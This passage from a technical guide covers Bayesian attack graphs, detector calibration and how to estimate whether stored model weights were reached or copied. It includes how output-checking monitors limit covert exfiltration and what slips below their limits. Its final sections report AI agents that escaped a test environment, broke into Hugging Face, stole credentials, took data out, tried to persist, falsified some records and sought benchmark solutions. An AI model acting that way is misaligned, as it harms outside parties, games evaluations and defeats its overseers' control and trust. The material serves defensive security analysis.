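Finally, the team should check whether any error rate in the range would change its decision. In the casino example in *From Reconnaissance to Response*, isolating the network is worthwhile if the probability of a breach is above 21.9%. At the ends of the published ranges for the detector's error rates, an alert raises that probability from 2% to between 26% and 66%. Isolation is worthwhile across this whole range, so more precise error rates would not change the decision. A lower prior might change it. With the least favourable error rates, isolation is not worthwhile if the probability of a breach before the alert was below about 1.6%, not far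 from the assumed 2%.

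## Tests against simulated and recorded attacks

A model may rank machines in the wrong order, so that a team searches a clean laptop before a compromised server, or it may rank them correctly but give them the wrong probabilities of compromise. If a model is well calibrated, about 30% of the machines it rates at 30% are compromised, and likewise for other probabilities. Good ranking is enough for deciding where to look first, but a rule such as "isolate the network above 21.9%", from the casino example, also requires good calibration.

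Checking either one requires knowing what the attacker actually did. Most researchers solve this by staging the attack themselves.

### One scripted attack in six versions

Xie and colleagues wrote a script of 23 events in which an attacker breaks into a web server, moves on to a file server, and replaces a shared program with a Trojan horse, a malicious program disguised as a harmless one. An administrator then runs it on a workstation, which gives the attacker control of that machine too. The script also includes harmless visits and file changes between these steps. The model receives only the alerts, some of which are false, late or missing. Its probability tables are set by hand. The table shows the main stages of the first run.

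| Latest alert the model had received | Machines actually compromised | Probability of compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Probe of the web server, which failed | None | Web server 83% |
| Nothing new | Web server | Web server 83% |
| Late alert about the web server break-in | Web server, file server | Web server 90%, file server 43% |
| Change to a shared file | Web server, file server | Web server 93%, file server 53%, workstation 51% |
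| Trojan found | Web server, file server | Web server 97%, file server 69%, workstation 60% |
| Trojan executed | All three | Web server 97%, file server 69%, workstation 100% |

The 83% in the first row is for an attack that failed. It is close to the 85% success rate that Xie and colleagues assign to easy exploits, so the model probably gave the attempt itself a probability near 1 and had no evidence about whether it had worked. A single run cannot show whether the figure is right, because even if 83% of such attempts succeed, some will fail.

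Some of the answers were also correct by coincidence. The file server's probability passed 50% after an alert about a changed file. The attacker was already on the server, but a legitimate user had made that change.

The model also gave an 85% probability that a detector on the host should have raised an alert, although none had arrived. Xie and colleagues count this as a success because the model had inferred a missing alert. But the model gave the same figure after the failed probe, when no alert was missing. They had also left the detector's output unobserved. Entering it as "no alert" would have lowered the 83%.

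The model did better at explaining the Trojan. It gave a 69% probability to the true cause, an attack on the file server's mount service. But it also gave 58% to an attack through the file-sharing settings, which was impossible because the flaw it required didn't exist. The vulnerability scanner had reported that flaw by mistake. The 60% for the workstation was too high at that moment, and Xie and colleagues call it a weak false alarm.

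The other five runs use the same 23 events with different alerts. In one, a false alert about the file-sharing attack arrives first, and the model still ranks the compromise of the file server (75%) above that attack (61%). In another, almost every alert is correct and on time, and Xie and colleagues report that the model does extremely well. They conclude that most answers were reasonably close to the truth. That is a fair description of the results for one attack, but the six runs are not independent tests because they all use that attack, and none covers a network that nobody attacks.

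### Adding evidence from the machines

Zhai and colleagues ran five real attacks on an isolated network of three computers: an attacker, a victim and a machine running Snort. They also replayed a day of harmless traffic from the 1999 DARPA data, which set off 325 false alerts. Their model then combined Snort's alerts with reports from file monitors, antivirus software and vulnerability scanners.

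In the attack described in most detail, the intruder takes over a file-transfer server and tries to install a remote-control program called BackOrifice. The antivirus software blocks it, so the intruder shuts down the antivirus software, installs BackOrifice and uses it to change a web page. Snort raises only two alerts about the attack. The table gives the model's confidence that each alert corresponded to a successful attack.

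| Alert | Real? | Before system evidence | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on the file-transfer server | Yes | 30% | 100% |
| Use of BackOrifice | Yes | 30% | 60% |
| 156 alerts about a network-management service, each | No | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| The same 156 alerts merged into one | No | 50% | 50% |
| 169 other alerts | No | 25% | 0% |

The evidence from the machines improved the ranking. Across the five attacks, alerts about successful attacks had an average confidence 1.5 to 1.8 times that of all other alerts before this evidence was added, and 14 to 28 times afterwards. Much of the gain came from ruling out attacks that could not have worked on the victim.

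The probabilities are less convincing. The model gives the merged alert a 50% probability, although all 156 alerts in it were false. The merging formula treats those alerts as independent, which makes it almost certain that at least one is a real attack. The result is apparently only 50% because the model uses a default value for a condition that nobody has checked. The 0% and 100% figures come from tables that allow no exceptions.

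The model also listed ten attacks that Snort might have missed. Six of them had succeeded, and a seventh had been attempted but failed. However, the model assigned a higher probability to the web page having been changed through a command shell than through a second installation of BackOrifice, which the intruder had used.

### Hidden links between cloud networks

Companies that rent machines from the same cloud provider are supposed to be isolated from each other. In *Probabilistic Inference of the Stealthy Bridges between Enterprise Networks in Cloud*, Sun, Dai and colleagues (2018) try to infer hidden connections that break this isolation. An attacker can create one by publishing a ready-made machine image with a hidden flaw and waiting for a company to use it, or by spying on a machine that shares the same physical hardware.

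The simulated attack has seven steps and crosses three companies, A, B and C. The attacker enters A's web server through a flawed image and gets from B to C through shared hardware. Nine pieces of evidence arrive during the attack.

| Evidence so far | Hidden link into A | Hidden link from B to C |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 14% |
| Three observations at A's web server | 75% | 25% |
| Unusual activity in the shared hardware's memory cache | 75% | 57% |
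| All nine | 89% | 73% |

After the first three observations, the model assigned a probability of 96% to the compromise of A's web server but only 75% to the hidden link, because the attacker could have got in another way. Alerts from other companies that had used the same image then raised the link's probability to 89%. This is a sensible use of an attack graph, since no single company could have drawn that conclusion from its own alerts.

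Sun and colleagues also found that a false alert raised the probability of the link into A from 54% to 75% when it was one of three pieces of evidence, and from 80% to 89% when it was one of nine. Sun and colleagues suggest giving alerts from unreliable detectors a lower confidence level. An alert has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.05, or 19, at the "very high" level and 0.55/0.45, or about 1.2, at the "low" level. Each level sets the miss rate equal to the false-positive rate, so the scale cannot represent a detector that often misses attacks but rarely raises false alarms.

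The hidden links exist in every run, so any model whose probabilities rise when alerts arrive would move towards the truth. To measure how often the method reports links that don't exist, the researchers would also need runs in which similar alerts have other causes.

### Testing a model on its own attacks

In their study of detector placement, Modelo-Howard and colleagues drew 50,000 simulated attacks from the Bayesian network they were testing, so the simulated attackers behave exactly as the model assumes. The test shows how much one could learn from the alerts if real attackers behaved the same way, but not whether they do.

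In one set of tests, a detector mainly affected the probabilities of nodes within three steps of it, which could change twice as much as those of nodes farther away. Distance also mattered when choosing detectors. For an online shop whose customer database was the target, one method picked the detector with the best ratio of benefit to cost. That detector was far from the database and indicated whether the attacker had reached it no better than chance. A second method picked the detector next to the database and did much better. With three or four detectors instead of one, the two methods performed similarly.

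The researchers also gave the model wrong probabilities for up to five attack steps, using either 0.6 or 0.8 for each entry. The model's answer varied by no more than 3 percentage points. This suggests that the model tolerates moderate errors in the difficulty of an attack step, but the test did not cover false-positive rates near zero, which can change the answer far more.

Modelo-Howard, Sweval and Bagchi, in *Secure Configuration of Intrusion Detection Sensors for Changing Enterprise Systems*, modelled a real system of 15 machines that provides simulation tools to thousands of users. They scanned the machines for vulnerabilities and built a graph of 90 nodes. They simulated the alerts and chose the sensors' error rates themselves. Their method can switch on only six of 18 possible sensors at a time. After alerts about the first steps of an attack, it uses the posterior probabilities to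 choose a new set of six.

The results were measured by the area under the ROC curve, which plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the alarm threshold varies. The area equals the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen compromise higher than a randomly chosen clean case, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

| Scenario | Fixed sensors | Sensors chosen during the attack |
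|---|---|---|
| Attack from the internet, fixed sensors around the databases | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Attack after the removal of one developer's machine | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Attack after the opening of a new connection to a database | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Attack from the internet, fixed sensors spread across the servers | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Attack from a developer's machine | 0.71 | 0.80 |

Choosing sensors during the attack improved the ranking every time. But even at its best, the model would rank a clean case above a compromised one about 20% of the time. The measure also doesn't assess calibration. Dividing every probability by ten would keep the order the same and so leave all the areas unchanged.

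### Human attackers and real incidents

Sommestad and Sandström (2015), in *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool*, compared an attack graph's predictions with the results of unscripted attacks by people. Two teams of Swedish security specialists spent two days attacking 199 virtual machines that belonged to eight fictitious organisations. Before the attacks, the researchers scanned the machines and used MulVAL to predict which ones the attackers could take over, without using any alerts. Xie and colleagues and Sun and colleagues also built their graphs with MulVAL.

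MulVAL poorly predicted which machines the teams would compromise. They compromised 29% of the machines it had classed as impossible to compromise. This was more than three times the rate for machines it had classed as possible to compromise, so that rate was below about 10%. The low rate is partly excusable, since an attacker with two days may not try every open route, but the 29% is harder to excuse. Sommestad and Sandström blame errors by the vulnerability scanner and the way MulVAL interpreted its reports.

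This matters for Bayesian attack graphs because anything judged "impossible" gets a probability of zero, which no alert can raise. The exercise probably exaggerates the problem, because the machines ran outdated software and the simulated users opened every attachment they received. Still, a small allowance for unknown attacks would not have corrected these predictions.

Two studies use records of real intrusions, though neither tests an attack graph. *Preemptive Intrusion Detection* (Cao, Badger and colleagues, 2015) examines 116 incidents at NCSA from 2008 to 2013. Its program labels each user as benign, suspicious or malicious using a factor graph, a relative of the Bayesian network whose links don't have to run from cause to effect. In one incident, an intruder logged in from outside with a stolen password, downloaded a file of program code and caused the login service to restart, events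 that could each be innocent but together suggest an attack.

The program detected 74% of the attacks, most of them before the intruder misused the system. NCSA had discovered all of these incidents only after the damage was done. The program also found six malicious users whom the analysts had missed.

*Identifying Compromised Users in Shared Computing Infrastructures* (Pecchia, Sharma and colleagues, 2011) uses a Bayesian network to combine alerts from several tools with users' profiles and find stolen accounts. On data from real incidents, the network removed about 80% of the false positives (users wrongly declared compromised).

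Both results are good evidence that combining weak signals works outside the laboratory. But both are counts of correct and incorrect verdicts, which depend on where the researchers set the threshold. They don't show whether a user rated at 30% has a 30% chance of being compromised.

### Measuring calibration

The usual way to score probabilities is the Brier score, the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

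Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

N is the number of cases, pᵢ is the stated probability for case i and oᵢ is its outcome. Lower scores are better. The score reflects both calibration and the ability to tell cases apart, but grouping the cases by their stated probability separates the two. The calibration part is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the actual frequency in each group, weighted by group size.

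Suppose two models each sort 1,000 machines into the same two groups. In the first group, 18 of 900 machines are compromised, and in the second, 30 of 100.

| | First group | Second group | Brier score | Part due to poor calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual frequency | 2% | 30% | | |
| Model A | 2% | 30% | 0.039 | 0 |
| Model B | 20% | 90% | 0.104 | 0.065 |

Both models rank the machines identically, so they have the same area under the ROC curve. But model B would trigger many unnecessary emergency responses. Its score is worse than the 0.046 that a team would get by giving every machine the overall rate of 4.8%.

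When most outcomes are the same, it is important to compare a model's score with that of a constant probability. Xie and colleagues checked their first run at eight points, and the web server was compromised at all but the first. The model's probabilities for that server have a Brier score of 0.099. Giving 87.5% every time, without reading any alerts, would score slightly worse, at 0.109. Nearly 90% of the model's score comes from the first check, where it gave a probability of 83% after the failed probe. Eight checks on one attack are far too few to judge the model or its calibration.

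None of the studies described here reports calibration on real intrusions. Kim and Dán (2025) measured error in simulations with a form of Brier score, but their model used the true probabilities of the simulated attacks. *ADAPTD* (2026) also relies on simulations. Tabia and Leray used recorded alerts, but their model predicted further alerts, not confirmed break-ins. These studies therefore give some support for using the models to decide where to look first, but very little for treating their percentages as accurate.

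A calibration study would be difficult because real compromises are rare. If a model gives 100 machines a 1% probability each and none is compromised, the true rate could still be anywhere from zero to about 3%. Undiscovered intrusions also distort the results. If 30 of 100 machines rated at 30% are compromised but investigators find only 15, a well-calibrated model will seem to overestimate the risk.

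Red-team exercises avoid the second problem, because the testers know which machines they reached. A team could record the model's probabilities throughout many exercises and score them afterwards. Every exercise includes an attacker, so this would test only the probability of compromise given an attacker. The team would have to use data from ordinary weeks, when some intrusions go unnoticed, to check the probability that anyone is attacking.

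## Estimating whether stored model weights have been reached

A security team protecting model weights needs to estimate both whether an intruder has reached them and whether the intruder has copied them. Copying leaves the original in place, so the team won't find anything missing, and removing the intruder doesn't recover the copy.

### Access, copying and presence

The running example uses a single node, W, for everything that happens at the weight store. This merges three events that need different responses:

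- **Access**: at some point, an intruder has been able to read the weights.
- **Copy**: a complete copy of the weights has left the company's network.
- **Presence**: an intruder still controls something on the network.

Once access or copy becomes true, it stays true whatever the team does later, but presence can become false when the team rebuilds machines and revokes passwords. An arrow runs from access to copy because nobody can copy a file they can't read.

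Separating the nodes also changes where the sensors go. The traffic detector responds to data leaving the store, so it belongs below the copy node. Suppose that 60% of intruders who reach the weights copy them within the week, and that the detector's rates of 0.7 and 0.01 now refer to copying. After the laptop and credentials alerts, the probability of access is 33.4%, as before, and the probability of a copy is 20.0%. The traffic detector then stays silent:

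| State | Probability before | Probability of silence | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access and copy | 0.200 | 0.30 | 0.060 | 7.1% |
| Access, no copy | 0.134 | 0.99 | 0.132 | 15.5% |
| No access | 0.666 | 0.99 | 0.659 | 77.4% |

The probability of access is 22.6%, compared with 13.2% in the simpler graph. The absence of an alert is weaker evidence against access here because an intruder may have reached the weights but not yet copied them.

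There is now about an 88% chance that an intruder controls the laptop or the build server. Suppose the team rebuilds both machines and revokes the credentials, and that this removes an intruder 90% of the time.

| Event | Before the rebuild | After the rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 22.6% | 22.6% |
| Copy | 7.1% | 7.1% |
| Presence | 88% | 8.8% |

The rebuild makes a future theft much less likely, but it doesn't affect the 7.1%. Quiet weeks afterwards don't affect it either, because an intruder who already has the file has little reason to return. Evidence about copying has to come from records made at the time, such as network logs, or from outside, such as the stolen model turning up elsewhere. Rebuilding a machine can destroy the records stored on it, so the team should save them first.

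### Detectors around the weights

Four kinds of detector are useful near the weight store, and each belongs below a particular node.

| Detector | Node | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Log of who opened the files | Access | An intruder who uses an employee's credentials |
| Decoy file | Access | An intruder who knows which file is real |
| Limit on outbound data, with an alarm | Copy | Theft below the limit, or by a route without one |
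| Check on the model's outputs | Copy | Theft slow enough to avoid notice, or by another route |

Access logs can record every read of the weights, so the difficulty is telling which reads are malicious. If an intruder could have edited the logs, the probability model also needs a node for log tampering.

**Decoy files** look like weights, but no legitimate program needs to open them. Suppose an intruder who reaches the store opens the decoy 30% of the time, and some harmless process opens it in 0.05% of weeks. With these invented rates, an alert has a likelihood ratio of 600, far higher than for any detector in the running example. But the absence of an alert has a ratio of 0.7, so an untouched decoy is only weak evidence that no intruder reached the store.

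**Limits on outbound data** lower the probability of a copy given access, and the alarm on the limit adds a sensor node to the graph. If no more than 5 GB a day can leave the store, an intruder with a week's access can take at most 35 GB, which is 3.5% of a 1 TB file. The probability of a complete copy by this route within that week is therefore zero, although the intruder may find a route that the limit doesn't cover. Anthropic has publicly announced limits of this kind for the systems that hold its weights.

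Each of these detectors has a miss rate that varies with the intruder. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) summarises five security levels for model weights from the research organisation RAND. A system at level 1 can probably stop amateurs, one at level 3 can probably stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and one at level 5 could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable institutions. An analyst can't convert these levels into error rates, but they can help decide which kinds of attacker need separate rows in a sensor's table, since a detector that works against criminal syndicates may miss nearly everything that a state intelligence agency does.

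### How well a check on outputs works

A server that runs a model for customers has to send out large amounts of text, so a tight limit on outbound data would break the service. Rinberg and colleagues instead propose having a separate, trusted machine rerun a random sample of the server's answers and flag any that the model was unlikely to have produced.

They tested the check on open models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, it limited the information that an intruder could send out unnoticed to less than 0.5% of the traffic. If the server sends out 1,000 GB a day, that is 5 GB. Copying a 1 TB model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. (The paper prints the traffic as "1000Gb", which normally means gigabits, but the one-day figure is correct only for gigabytes.)

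The 0.5% is a limit on speed, not a true-positive rate. An intruder who stays under the limit raises no more flags than normal traffic, so for slow theft the absence of flags has a likelihood ratio of 1. For theft well above the limit, the absence of flags is strong evidence against copying if the intruder can't predict which answers the machine will rerun. A team that uses the check should therefore give fast and slow copying separate nodes.

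The paper's abstract gives the false-positive rate as below 10⁻² (1%), but its list of contributions gives it as 10⁻²% (0.01%). The smaller figure is almost certainly intended, because it is consistent with both statements and the researchers have elsewhere described the rate as about 0.01%.

The probability of theft after an alert depends heavily on the check's false-positive rate. If one answer in 1,000 carries stolen data and the check catches half of these, a flagged answer has an 83% probability of carrying stolen data when the false-positive rate is 0.01%, but less than 5% when it is 1%.

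It is also unclear whether the false-positive rate applies to whole answers or single tokens, the word fragments that a model produces one at a time. Rinberg and colleagues define the rate for a whole answer, but their basic rule flags single tokens. If 0.01% is the rate per token and errors are independent, about 5% of harmless 500-token answers would contain a flag. At 1% per token, about 99% would. A team using the check as a sensor should count how many harmless answers it flags in the team's own traffic.

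The results also assume that the rerunning machine and its logs are trustworthy and that the intruder has no other way to get the weights out, such as a stolen backup. The limit grows with traffic. A service that sends out 10,000 GB a day would let 50 GB a day through unnoticed, so the same theft would take 20 days.

### A theft that takes 200 days

Slowing a theft gives other detectors more time to find the intruder. Suppose they have a 2% chance of raising an alert on each day of a theft and a 0.1% chance of a false alarm on each day without one. If the days are independent, then over 200 days

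P(at least one alert | theft) = 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ = 98%

P(at least one alert | no theft) = 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ = 18%

In half of all thefts, the first alert would come within 35 days, when the intruder would have at most 175 of the 1,000 GB. Rinberg and colleagues point out that a very slow theft may also fail because the model could be out of date by the time the copy is complete.

An 18% chance of a false alarm means that the team can't treat one alert as proof. The number of alerts is much more informative:

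| Alerts in 200 days | Probability if there is a theft | Probability if there is none | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 81.9% | 0.02 |
| One | 7.2% | 16.4% | 0.44 |
| Two or more | 91.1% | 1.7% | 52 |

The figures assume that the theft continues after an alert. A single alert multiplies the odds of a theft in progress by 20 on the day it arrives. But if it is the only alert in the 200 days, the whole record is mild evidence against a theft, because a theft would have caused four alerts on average.

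The 98% depends heavily on the assumption that days are independent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the detectors cannot detect this kind of intruder at all, and a 50% chance that they detect it with probability 4% each day. The average is still 2% a day, but the chance of at least one alert in 200 days is only 50%. Two hundred quiet days would then multiply the odds of a theft by about 0.6 instead of 0.02.

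The chance of detection also depends on what the detectors respond to. If they respond to an intruder's programs on the server, each extra day is another chance to detect those programs. If they respond to the volume of data, an intruder who takes 1/200 as much each day may also be 1/200 as likely to set them off on a given day. A detector with a 2% chance of detecting a one-day theft would then have a 0.01% chance each day, and still about a 2% chance over 200 days.

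Routine rebuilding helps against slow theft, because the intruder has to be present the whole time. If the team rebuilds the servers every 30 days and each rebuild misses an intruder one time in five, an intruder's chance of surviving all six rebuilds in 200 days is 0.2⁶, or less than 0.01%. But this calculation assumes that the rebuilds are independent. An intruder hidden in the software that does the rebuilding would survive every time. An intruder who can get back in after a rebuild could resume the copy where it stopped.

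### The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 700 agents took part.

The agents were not after model weights. Hugging Face believes they wanted the solutions to ExploitGym, the benchmark OpenAI was testing them on. Wijk and colleagues, who examined the agents' records at OpenAI, conclude that they mainly wanted to find out how the test was scored. The case shows how an AI company's detectors can respond to an intrusion, but it doesn't help estimate how often intruders try to steal weights.

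Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) is a timeline of the attack. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes its summary, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) breaks them down by day:

| Day | Actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 | Escape from the test environment and setting up a base outside it |
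| Friday 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 | Spread through Hugging Face's computing clusters |
| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 | Internal network and source code, using stolen credentials |
| Monday 13 July | 1,130 | Taking data out, trying to stay, and cleaning up |

Alerts came from software that monitors running programs and from the system that collects security logs. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that a language model sorts these alerts to separate real signals from daily noise.

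Accounts disagree about when the alerts were joined into one incident. Hugging Face credits the correlation of signals with flagging the compromise, while noze reports that correlation was missing during the attack. In *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, Hatagale writes that the software joined the alerts but didn't raise their priority or page the staff on call. This version explains more of the evidence and fits the company's repairs. Hugging Face changed its alerting so that a serious signal now reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

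The disclosure, published on Thursday 16 July, dates the detection to "earlier this week", which means Monday 13 July at the earliest. The security team cut the agents' network access that day. By the end of Sunday, the agents had carried out 94% of the recorded actions.

**What the agents reached.** The three nodes have different answers:

| Event | What Hugging Face found |
|---|---|
| Access | Five datasets that appear to hold benchmark challenges and solutions, records of search queries, and several of the company's credentials |
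| Copy | No bulk extraction, according to network logs |
| Presence | Ended, after the company rebuilt the affected machines and revoked the credentials |

Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the absence of bulk extraction in the logs doesn't mean nothing left. The agents sent the results of their commands out through the platform itself. Hatagale counts only 56 actions that took data out, about 0.3% of the total. Network logs are good evidence against the loss of a 1 TB file, which is hard to overlook, but much weaker evidence against the loss of a few small files or a password.

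A simple log scan can also miss most stolen secrets. According to noze, one such scan found only a quarter of those that investigators later recovered, because the agents had encoded the rest. If a team assumes such a scan has a true-positive rate of 0.25 for any one secret and no false positives, a clean result lowers the probability that the secret was stolen from 50% to only 43%.

Hugging Face rebuilt the sequence of events partly from logs it retrieved from the agents' outside base, so some of the records came from the intruders. Wijk and colleagues evaluated a separate set of records, transcripts at OpenAI, and found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of them, though only on a small scale. An intruder had a chance to alter both sets of records, so both need a tampering node.

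### The same alerts on a small graph

Patel (2026), in *What the Hugging Face Incident Teaches Us About Behavioral Detection*, observes that many of the agents' actions would look legitimate on their own. Administrators also create credentials, start programs with special privileges and connect new machines to the network. A small graph with three nodes in a row shows how much it matters to read such alerts together. **All its probabilities are illustrative**, not estimates for Hugging Face.

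- **Worker**: an intruder runs code on a machine that processes users' data. Probability 0.01 for a given weekend.
- **Credentials**: the intruder has credentials for the wider cluster. Probability 0.5 if the worker node is true, otherwise 0.
- **Data**: the intruder has reached internal data. Probability 0.6 if the credentials node is true, otherwise 0.

The worker and credentials nodes each have a sensor with a true-positive rate of 0.5 and a false-positive rate of 0.1. The sensor on the data node has rates of 0.4 and 0.05.

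| What the team reads | Probability that the intruder has reached internal data |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.3% |
| Worker alert only | 1.4% |
| Credentials alert only | 1.5% |
| Data alert only | 2.4% |
| All three alerts | 36% |

An analyst could reasonably leave any one of these alerts until Monday if it came alone, but the three together justify waking somebody up. This result depends on the sensors erring independently. If a routine software release also set off all three in one weekend out of 1,000, the probability after three alerts would be about 17%.

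The calculation is useful only if somebody acts on it. If Hatagale's account is right, Hugging Face's software had made roughly the right inference, but the rule for when to page a person failed. A team can avoid this by deciding in advance what probability at each node requires paging someone, with a lower threshold for the weight store than for an ordinary server.

A graph drawn by Hugging Face alone would also have left out the earliest evidence. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs in the weeks before the breach. On 4 July, for example, agents overloaded an internal software repository and caused an outage (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI discovered its role only when it asked for its agents' credentials to be revoked and learned that they had already been revoked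 because of the attack. OpenAI's technical report concludes that security controls must be independent of one another.

### Faster attackers

The probabilities in an attack graph refer to a period of time, and most experience of how long an attack takes comes from human intruders. At Hugging Face, the agents went from one machine to administrator control of several clusters in about thirteen hours, by Hatagale's count. In the two-week example with the laptop and the credentials, an intruder could steal credentials during a week only if they already held the laptop at the start of it, which would rule out an attack this fast.

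A faster intruder changes several numbers in the graph. In the running example, the chance of stealing credentials is 0.3 a week. An intruder who worked ten times as fast, with the same chance of success per unit of work, would succeed within the week with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. Detectors that run on a schedule also get fewer chances. A daily scan has a 54% chance of falling within a given thirteen-hour period. Even if it detects 80% of intruders who are present, it would catch an intrusion of that length in time only 43% of the time.

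On the other hand, fast attackers set off more alerts. If each action has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of triggering an alert, a careful person who takes 100 actions has about a 10% chance of triggering at least one. The 7,677 actions on 11 July would almost certainly trigger at least one, and nearly eight on average. Hugging Face concluded, in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, that AI agents increase the number of paths an attacker can test and the amount of evidence defenders must interpret. The true-positive rate for the whole intrusion may therefore rise while the time left to respond falls. A team should use time steps of an hour or less and measure how often its detectors alert before the attacker reaches the next node.

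A team can revise its step probabilities before an attack like the one on Hugging Face happens. Barry (2026), in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, argues that benchmarks and expert assessments had already pointed to models capable of such an attack. Such benchmarks are evidence about how often attack steps succeed, not about how often detectors miss them. But a team that based its step probabilities on human intruders should expect them to be too low for an attack by AI agents.

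The delay caused by the limit on outbound data depends less on the attacker's speed. Suppose an intruder once needed 13 weeks to reach the weights and now needs 13 hours. At 5 GB a day, copying 1 TB still takes 200 days, so the total falls from 291 days to about 201, unless the intruder can find a faster way to send the data out.
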